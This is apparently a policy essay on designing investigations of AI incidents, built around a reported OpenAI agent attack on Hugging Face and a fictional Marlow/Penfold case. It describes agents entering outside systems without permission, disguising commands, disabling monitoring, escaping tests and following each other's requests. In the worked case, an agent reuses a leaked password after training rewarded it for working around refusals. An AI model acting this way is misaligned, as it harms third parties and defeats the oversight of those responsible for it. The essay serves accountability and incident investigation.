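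The EU has the closest thing to a public investigator. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and require access to it, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would cover the model access that OpenAI denied its outside investigators. But the Commission's task is to check compliance and assess large-scale risks, and these articles do not provide for sworn testimony from staff. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI might argue that the Commission could not examine that model.

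The White House accord of September 2026 is nonbinding, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that companies would have to make the commitments "more specific". On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure.

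Whistleblower laws matter here because an investigator needs people who will talk. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after he had served as its contact with METR, could not rely on this part of the law merely because he had spoken to METR. Telling a federal investigator about the same danger could qualify for protection, which is a practical advantage of a public body.

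### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack mostly by writing letters. On 30 July, Branch (2026) had called for hearings on behalf of the campaign group Public Citizen in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. He particularly wanted to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the agents and before OpenAI noticed them. That question is about OpenAI's staff and monitoring, which the company later excluded from the outside investigation.

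In September two senators sent OpenAI detailed questions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked 16, with a deadline of 1 October, and called it reckless that the company had gone on testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, wanted answers by 24 September. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, when the safety committee of its board had learned of the breaches, and what recommendations by that committee, if any, the company had rejected. These are good questions about responsibility, but a senator's letter has no legal force, so a company can answer selectively, as OpenAI may have done with an earlier letter from House Democrats.

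Congressional committees can issue subpoenas. LaCasse reports that House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with that power, in case they won the House in November. Members of existing committees might resist losing jurisdiction to it, and the new House does not meet until January 2027. Even with subpoena power, a committee has a weakness as an investigator, because its members belong to parties and want hearings that attract attention.

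The states moved faster. In August, a coalition of 15 states, including Alabama, demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama then issued its own subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, several on subjects that OpenAI had ruled out for METR, such as its safety measures and other break-ins by its models. The instructions guard against many of the tricks seen in the abuse inquiries. OpenAI must preserve relevant records, list every document it withholds as privileged, and say who destroyed any missing document, when and why. The people who compile the response must sign an affidavit.

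One of Alabama's requests to OpenAI is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those people are obvious witnesses, but OpenAI has to compile the list, which would give its managers a complete register of internal critics. An investigator could get the same evidence more safely by asking for the written warnings and directly contacting the employees who wrote them.

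Alabama relied on its consumer protection law against deceptive trade practices. That law lets the state gather documents about what OpenAI did and said, but it was not designed for a technical inquiry into why a model attacked another company. Prosecutors also do not have to publish what they learn.

California's case has gone furthest. The state opened a formal investigation and, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), served a subpoena at the end of September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta called OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community that a court can order someone to stop. He wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices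 and take away profits from the allegedly risky conduct. He also called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The same problem at other companies is a reason to investigate them too, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim.

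So far, consent has produced more technical evidence than compulsion. OpenAI gave its invited investigators about 1,300 transcripts within weeks, while California says its subpoenas yielded very little. If that is right, OpenAI was probably more careful with California because the state was preparing to sue it, whereas METR had no power to punish it. But the state did obtain OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 escapes during tests, which METR did not. A body with the power to demand evidence but not to prosecute might get both kinds of information, as the transport board often does.

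### Proposals for a federal investigator

The main federal bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it would count loss of control over a model as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, so the July escape would probably have qualified.

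The largest developers, perhaps five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. That organisation would have 72 hours to alert the government to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether these organisations were still independent of the companies paying them. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days in an emergency, and then for another 90 days.

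However, the bill as introduced contains no power to investigate. Officials could receive a report but could not subpoena the logs behind it. In an emergency, the government could shut down a model but would have no way to establish what the model had done. The sponsors also left out the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft, so an employee could lose their job for using the bill's confidential reporting channel. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including parts of those in California, New York and Illinois. Replacing several state regimes with one national rule is reasonable if the national rule is stronger, but this bill does little to strengthen investigations.

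Congress had not passed it by early December. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, wants Congress to legislate. At an event in August, its managing director for US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate (LawAI, 2026). Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) summarises a fuller proposal that Arnold and his colleague Stephan Llerena made in *The Guardian* in September. They want a federal body, modelled on the transport board, that could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in groups such as METR.

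The proposal also includes protections for companies. An investigation would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident. Some confidential information would have legal protection, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several overlapping inquiries. Giving one agency priority is attractive to a company currently dealing with senators, Alabama, California and, as Duball reports, a likely probe by the Federal Trade Commission. But too strong a priority could delay the state cases, and California's suit has already made public information that no federal official had disclosed.

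The restriction to a single incident is harder to defend. OpenAI used a similar limit to keep METR from asking whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. By 30 September the company had sent notices to 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball. An agency confined to one of those cases might miss their common cause. The transport board can study recurring problems as well as individual crashes, and an AI investigator would need the same freedom.

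For now this remains a proposal. No American body has both the legal power and the technical task of investigating an AI incident.

### Objections to compulsory powers

A public investigator is the best choice for the most serious incidents because it is the only one of the three that a company cannot refuse or dismiss. But there are good arguments against creating one, and some are stronger for AI than for aviation.

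Companies might disclose less if their own reports can be used against them in legal complaints. Much of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from companies that searched their own records and published the results. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. After seeing this, a lawyer for a rival company could advise it against publishing such research.

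Aviation has dealt with this problem by separating learning from punishment. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and the transport board investigates accidents whether or not anyone has confessed. Voluntary reporting has coexisted with subpoenas for half a century. But pilots have a strong reason to want immunity because they can lose their licences, and AI engineers hold no licence, so protection for AI companies would have to cover lawsuits or fines to have the same effect. It should not cover concealment. The alternative does not guarantee full candour either, since by California's account OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of those escapes.

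Expertise is scarce, and the government pays less than AI companies do. The transport board's party system partly solves this by having Boeing's engineers explain Boeing's planes under the direction of public officials. In an AI case, OpenAI and Hugging Face could both have supplied engineers. Public officials would still need enough skill to notice a misleading explanation, so the agency could not be staffed only by lawyers who rely on the company for everything technical. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit capable AI researchers. But LawAI notes that the institute was also among the organisations that disclosed their own containment failures last summer. When a government body that tests dangerous models has an accident, a separate body should investigate it. Congress separated the transport board from the Department of Transportation for a similar reason.

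Of the objections, political control is the hardest to answer from the record. A government could use an investigator to harass a company it disliked or to protect one it favoured. The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows how easily an administration can stop an inquiry. A statute, fixed terms and a balance of parties make political interference harder, but they offer less protection than they once did. President Trump removed the transport board's vice-chair in May 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protections that had limited a president's power to remove agency officials. Congress can still guarantee that an agency exists and require it to publish its reports, but it can no longer do much to protect the people who run it.

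That is a good reason to keep other kinds of investigation available. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and investigators invited by a company can keep working whoever is in office. It is a weaker reason to rely on consent alone, because a company under political pressure can also withdraw its consent.

Companies fear that officials would leak their secrets. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison. The transport board can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, but the law normally requires it to notify the company first and hear its objections. In the Alaska Airlines case, it was the manufacturer that released confidential information. Theft is a more serious risk than leaks by officials, because hackers have broken into federal systems before and a copy of an advanced model would be an exceptionally valuable target.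 Investigators could reduce this risk by testing the model at the company instead of taking a copy away.

Finally, public investigations are slow. The transport board published its preliminary report on the Alaska Airlines accident after a month, but took about seventeen months to determine the probable cause. The cyber board spent nearly eight months on Microsoft, whereas OpenAI's outside investigators published four weeks after agreeing terms. Speed matters more for AI than for aircraft, which stay in service for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack, and Blumenthal's letter notes that the company itself described the new model as less monitorable. A final report after seventeen months would probably concern models that few people still used.

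However, aviation authorities can act before the final report. The regulator grounded similar planes the day after the Alaska Airlines accident, and the board can issue urgent recommendations at any point. An AI investigator could do the same as soon as it identifies a danger. Investigations that depend on company consent can also be slow, as the long wait for METR's report on Anthropic's incidents shows.

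## A design for investigating AI incidents

An AI investigation needs a procedure that everyone has agreed on before the incident, because afterwards the company has a reason to bargain over every part of it. This section proposes a design. Most of its parts have precedents, but nobody has tried them together on an AI company. The section first assumes that Congress has created a public investigator with compulsory powers, then considers what a contract could do without such an investigator.

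### When an investigation starts

METR wants companies to log every incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, as The Decoder reports. The company should not decide which ones are the worst. An investigation would open automatically if any of these things happened:

- An agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission.
- An agent takes administrator control of the company's own systems without authority, or disables or falsifies its monitoring.
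- An agent's unauthorised act injures someone or causes more than $1 million of damage.
- A failure recurs within a year of the company saying it had repaired it.

Many abuse inquiries began only after pressure from a newspaper or prosecutor, and California's reporting law can miss an AI escape that injures nobody. Fixed criteria for opening an inquiry would address both problems but produce many cases. If OpenAI's agents did escape during tests more than 80 times, a full inquiry into each escape would leave few qualified investigators for other cases. The public investigator should therefore be able to combine related incidents, or close a minor one within days and publish the reasons.

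More seriously, a company could avoid investigations by monitoring its agents less. Victims, employees and cloud providers must therefore also be able to report incidents, and if an outsider finds one first, the investigation should automatically cover the company's monitoring. These measures would still miss failures that only the company could notice, so the public investigator would also need to inspect a random sample of logs each year.

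### What the company must keep

Records can disappear while people argue about who should see them, as happened at the gymnastics ranch in Texas. The trigger for an investigation should therefore automatically bar anyone from deleting or altering evidence. Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that investigators of AI agents need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public notices described the attack but didn't explain why the agent followed the instructions. To find out, investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

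*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks such evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of a chip's memory may last for less than one request, while training data can last for years. The longer-lasting evidence is often the most useful for finding a cause, but the victim can seldom get access to it. The table combines the two frameworks and adds staff records.

| Evidence | What it helps explain | When it may disappear | What the company must do |
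|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent received, wrote and did, including written reasoning | What it was responding to and planning | As soon as the request ends | Record it at the time |
| Tool permissions, credentials, errors and changes | Whether the agent had too much access | When the session ends | Record it at the time |
| Model version, settings and random seeds | Whether later tests use the same system | At the next update | Log them with every run |
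| Shared files and agents' stored memory | How agents worked together | When someone cleans the system | Copy them before repairs |
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) and change logs | Whether an update introduced the behaviour | When the company retires the model | Save an encrypted copy |
| Training data, human feedback and reward records | What training encouraged | When the company replaces or deletes them | Freeze them |
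| Staff messages and alarms | Who knew, and when | At the next routine deletion | Freeze them |

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days would have been too short in OpenAI's case, because the outside investigators arrived about nine weeks after the first warning sign. It would be reasonable to keep records from internal test agents for a year, since those agents seldom handle customers' data. Customers' conversations need a shorter limit, which the company would extend only for material relevant to an incident.

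Storing the text is cheap. If 30,000 agents each produced five million tokens, at four bytes per token, the text would take up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Securing the archive would cost more, because it would contain passwords, private messages and a working copy of a dangerous model. The company and the public investigator could each hold a key, with both keys needed to open the archive.

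Security staff should cut off the agents, then copy the system, then repair it. They may object that copying the system delays its repair. If copying would let an attack spread, they could skip it and record why.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The company also has to show that nobody altered the records before the freeze. A tamper-evident log does this with hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint completely. Each new fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

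fingerprint 50 = H(record 50, fingerprint 49)

H calculates each fingerprint from the current record and the previous fingerprint, so altering record 50 changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to an outsider every few minutes, it cannot rewrite older records without creating a mismatch with the outsider's copies.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for AI agents. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per recorded event, and it detected every edit, deletion and reordering in tests that mostly used simulated work. Publishing the fingerprints on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, but parties who agree in advance on a trusted timestamping service don't need the blockchain. The method also works at scale. *Right to History* (2026) notes that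 public logs already protect billions of website security certificates in a similar way, and cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only a 3-kilobyte proof.

A fingerprint cannot prove that a record was true when the system made it, or that the system recorded everything. When OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, a fingerprinted log would have recorded the commands in their disguised form. The recorder therefore has to run on a separate machine that agents cannot reach, and investigators should compare its records with network traffic. In October 2026, METR argued for treating such monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out models' reasoning, partly for privacy and commercial reasons. Investigators need that reasoning, so the company should encrypt and fingerprint it too.

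### Who investigates and who pays

The US Olympic Committee and OpenAI both chose their own investigators. Under the proposed design, the public investigator would instead appoint a team within a few days from its standing pool of engineers, statisticians, lawyers and interviewers. The company and the victim could each reject one proposed member without giving a reason. Only a judge could remove an investigator, on grounds listed in advance.

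The pool of investigators would be small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, estimates that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of them need the companies' cooperation for their other work. The proposal suggests training academics as auditors and using recent company employees only for narrow technical tasks. Lead investigators should agree not to test the company's models for two years after the investigation. They would lose work as a result, so the pool would have to pay them a retainer.

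An annual levy on the largest developers should fund the investigations, so that no company can withhold a fee or be billed for reporting an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates $300,000–$600,000 for a basic audit and $1 million or more for a deeper one. Incident inquiries would probably cost more, since Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing in six days. A reasonable first guess is $2 million for a quick factual report and $6 million for an inquiry into causes. The $8 million total is close to the $8.3 million Penn State spent on Freeh's investigation.

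Careful companies could fairly complain about paying for careless ones. The regime could partly address this by charging a company for any extra work its obstruction causes.

### Terms and access

OpenAI kept most questions about causes and safeguards out of its investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). The standard terms should cover what happened, who knew, why it happened and whether it was part of a pattern.

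Investigations should cover both the agents and the people in charge, because examining only one could miss much of the explanation. A critic quoted by Scientific American warned that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, stressed that agents had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful.

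The investigator could widen the dates or questions as the evidence required. Widening them would delay the investigation, and staff who had already given evidence under the narrower terms would need to be told.

Investigators would search the company's records themselves. They would then repeat the OpenAI investigation's sampling test using records from outside the company. If they could match all 300 entries in a random sample of the victim's server logs to agent actions in the company's records, they could be 95% confident that those records were missing less than 1% of the logged activity.

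If a company withheld records without good reason, investigators could assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable (an adverse inference). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same for audits. The inference should apply only to the company, because an employee may have had no say in the refusal.

Companies will object, with reason, that outside investigators could leak their secrets or lose them to hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Sensitive records should therefore stay on the company's premises, with a log of every search.

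### Testing the model and its training

OpenAI's outside investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack. Under this regime, investigators would use the encrypted copy on isolated machines at the company, with imitation websites in place of the internet. They would first check the copy's fingerprint against the one logged during the incident to make sure they were testing the same version.

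The company's staff could maintain the machines but not watch or influence the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets. They have so far tried it only with small systems that were not in commercial use, so a guarded room is more practical for now. Running a model that has attacked someone is dangerous, so investigators would start with one agent at a time. They would repeat each test many times, because a model can respond differently to the same situation.

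Investigators would analyse the transcripts with at least two models from developers unconnected with the incident. A different model from the company involved may not be independent enough, because one model can generate training data for another. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine whether OpenAI's research model might have influenced its products in this way.

Investigators could measure how much misconduct the analyst models miss by secretly adding 50 transcripts with known misconduct. If a model found only 40 of them, it would be missing about a fifth of such cases. People would check the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, since unrelated models can still miss the same things. This would take weeks.

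Finding a cause in training is harder. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this. Three kinds of evidence would help, in increasing order of strength:

1. A search of the training records to count how often the company had rewarded similar behaviour.
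2. A comparison of saved versions of the model, to find when the behaviour first appeared.
3. An experiment that retrains an earlier version without the suspected cause.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* warns that techniques for linking behaviour to training data provide indications, not automatic proof. Retraining gives better evidence but can be very expensive, and a smaller experiment may not reproduce what happened in the full model. Investigators should state which kinds of evidence they have and avoid naming a single cause when several may have combined.

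### Staff, criticism and publication

After OpenAI fired the person who was its contact with METR, future witnesses may want firm protection. The company would release staff from confidentiality agreements, pay for them to have their own lawyers and, for two years, accept outside review before firing anyone who had substantially helped the investigation. Managers who might worry that this protects an employee who leaks secrets could still suspend that person's access.

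The investigators would show everyone they criticise the relevant passages and allow 15 days for a reply, a chance that the people Freeh blamed did not have. The company would have one chance to correct facts, not the repeated rounds of comments that OpenAI had. Allowing replies would add at least two weeks and give the company time to prepare its publicity, but without them a mistake in the report could ruin someone's career.

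The investigator would publish the report with a log of redactions, so that no organisation could withhold it as Cologne's archdiocese did. A neutral arbiter with technical advice would rule on disputed redactions within 30 days. The arbiter could still misjudge which details would help attackers.

The company would publish a dated response within a month. A monitor who had not worked on the investigation would then test the repairs, because an organisation can easily accept a recommendation and then abandon it, as Southern Baptist leaders did. Monitoring costs money long after public interest has faded. The company may also have replaced the model by then, so each recommendation should specify a result, such as agents being unable to reach outside systems, rather than particular software.

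### Two reports, and limits on punishment

The public needs some facts within weeks, but a sound inquiry into causes takes months, so investigators would publish two reports. The first, due after 30 days, would cover which systems were involved, what they did, and whether anyone was still in danger. It would make no findings about motive or blame. The second, after about six months, would cover causes and responsibility. Investigators would issue urgent warnings whenever they were needed.

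A company might treat the first report as the end of the matter. The levy would therefore set aside money for the second report before work began, and the first report would list the questions still open.

The investigator would not recommend fines, dismissals or charges. The limits on using the transportation board's reports in lawsuits would also apply to the investigator's reports. Employees who promptly reported their own honest mistakes would be protected from dismissal for them. That protection would not cover lying, destroying evidence or deliberately causing harm.

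This separation cannot be complete. A public finding that an executive ignored a warning will damage that person's career, even if no court can use it. But leaving the finding out would hide part of the cause.

### A worked case

Suppose this regime is law in 2027. Marlow, a fictional AI company, is testing agents that plan deliveries. Penfold, a fictional freight company, is not involved in the test.

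| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Marlow starts 400 agents. Some of their tasks require prices that they have no permitted way to find. |
| 3 March | An agent finds a Penfold password in public code, enters its booking system and shares the password with 30 other agents. |
| 4 March | Penfold locks them out and alerts Marlow, which cuts off the agents, freezes the evidence and reports the incident. |
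| 8 March | The public investigator appoints a team. |
| 10 March | The team publishes its terms of reference and starts work at Marlow. |
| 22 March | The completeness test fails. |
| 24 March | The team extends the period under investigation back to 1 February. |
| 9 April | The team publishes its factual report. |
| May to August | The team interviews staff, tests the model and resolves disputes over evidence. |
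| 1 September | People whom the team criticises receive the relevant passages. |
| 30 September | The team publishes its report on causes, with a redaction log. |
| 30 October | Marlow publishes its response. |
| 30 April 2028 | A separate monitor reports on whether the repairs work. |

The terms of reference could fit on one page:

1. **Events:** Establish which agents entered Penfold's systems between 1 and 4 March 2027, how they did so, and what they read or changed.
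2. **Knowledge:** Establish who at Marlow had warning of the danger and what they did about it.
3. **Causes:** Examine the agents' instructions, tools, safeguards and training.
4. **Pattern:** Establish whether Marlow's models have behaved similarly elsewhere.
5. **Access:** Search records, run the models and interview current and former staff.
6. **Changes:** Extend the dates or questions if the evidence requires it, and publish the reasons.
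7. **Reports:** Publish the facts by 9 April and the causes by 30 September.
8. **Limits:** Make no recommendation about punishment. Refer any immediate danger to the authorities at once.

For the completeness test, the team samples 300 entries from Penfold's logs and cannot match 21 of them. Marlow then discovers that agents in a February test had used the same password and that their transcripts were in a different archive. After Marlow adds these transcripts, the team matches all 300 entries in a new sample. The April report gives the confirmed facts about March and says the February activity is still under investigation.

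In May, an engineer tells the team that she emailed her manager on 12 February to warn that test agents could reach outside systems. The manager forwarded the email to Marlow's lawyer, who attached it to a memo for the chief operating officer on 19 February. Marlow claims privilege over both the email and the memo.

A retired judge reads them and rules that the engineer's email is an ordinary business record, which did not become privileged when someone sent it to a lawyer. Marlow must hand it over but may keep the lawyer's advice private. The chief operating officer must say when she read the warning, but need not say what the lawyer told her.

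The officer says she read the warning on 19 February and believed a new internet filter had solved the problem. A message she sent to the security team three days later supports her account. The investigators therefore find that she knew of the danger and failed to check that the filter worked, but not that she ignored the warning.

The second dispute is about training. Marlow had rewarded agents for finding another way to finish a task after a system refused them access. The team runs the withdrawn model 300 times against a copy of Penfold's booking system, and it breaks in 27 times. Marlow's engineers, under supervision, then retrain a January version without the reward, and it breaks in 3 times out of 300. The drop from 9% to 1% is too large to attribute to chance. The reward was probably a major cause in this setting, but the remaining break-ins suggest it was not the only one.

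Marlow wants to remove the whole passage as a trade secret. The arbiter lets it withhold the reward formula for one year, but orders it to publish a general description and the test results. A regulator's experts read the formula and confirm that it fits the description. The redaction log records that one page is missing and that the finding still has substantial published support.

### If there are no legal powers

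Suppose Congress has passed no such law. Before the incident, Marlow could still have signed a contract with an independent trustee, such as a nonprofit with no funding from AI companies. The contract would contain the same triggers, terms and deadlines. The trustee would appoint the team, and Marlow would deposit the full $8 million in advance. Marlow could leave the contract only after a year's public notice, and the contract would still cover an incident during that year.

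A company has some reason to sign an investigation contract before anything goes wrong, because it does not yet know whether it will be the attacker or the victim. If several companies signed the same contract, each would gain a right to answers from the others. In September 2026, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That pact could include a common investigation contract, and large customers and insurers could also insist on one.

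The contract would have changed the Marlow case in several ways:

- Penfold could refuse to share its logs, which would remove the best completeness test.
- Former employees and cloud providers could refuse to cooperate.
- Marlow could let a retired judge read the disputed memo, but a court might later decide that this had weakened its claim to privilege.
- Prosecutors and people suing Marlow might obtain the interview notes, because a private promise of confidentiality does not bind them.
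- The team would have no legal protection from a defamation suit beyond the ordinary law.

Marlow could also break the contract. An arbitrator could order it to hand over the records, and a court could enforce the order, but this might take months. American courts generally won't enforce a contract term whose only purpose is to punish, so a huge fine for refusing would be unreliable. The deposit is more useful because, if Marlow stopped cooperating, the trustee could spend it on an inquiry using Penfold's evidence and willing witnesses, and publish a list of what Marlow had refused to provide. Without Marlow's cooperation, the report would be much weaker on training and on what managers knew.

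Even so, a contract would improve on the arrangement at OpenAI, which agreed terms only after the attack and could redact any non-public information. Marlow would have given up the ability to choose the terms and redactions before it knew what the investigators might find.

### What companies can do now

Companies could adopt most of the regime without waiting for Congress, but only for their own records and staff.

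| Step | What a company can do now | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Publish fixed criteria and let outsiders invoke them | Require every large developer to report and submit to investigation |
| Preservation | Keep tamper-evident logs and freeze them automatically | Punish destruction and settle conflicts with privacy rules |
| Appointment | Give the choice to an independent trustee | Create a public investigator |
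| Funding | Deposit the money in advance | Impose a levy |
| Terms | Accept standard questions and the right to widen them | Let investigators follow evidence into other organisations |
| Access | Prepare a secure room and allow direct searches | Compel cloud providers and other outsiders to produce evidence |
| Interviews | Protect witnesses from retaliation and release them from confidentiality agreements | Compel testimony and limit its use in lawsuits |
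| Review | Accept a single round of corrections | Protect investigators who act in good faith from lawsuits |
| Publication | Accept an arbiter's rulings | Give the arbiter's rulings legal force |
| Follow-through | Publish a dated response and pay an outside monitor | Impose automatic penalties for missed deadlines |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Investigators would need similar protection, because an AI company can afford a lawsuit much more easily than they can.

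Logging should come first, because reasoning, tool records and alarms that nobody saved cannot be recovered later. By contrast, a company can sign a contract quickly, and Congress can grant new powers after the next incident.
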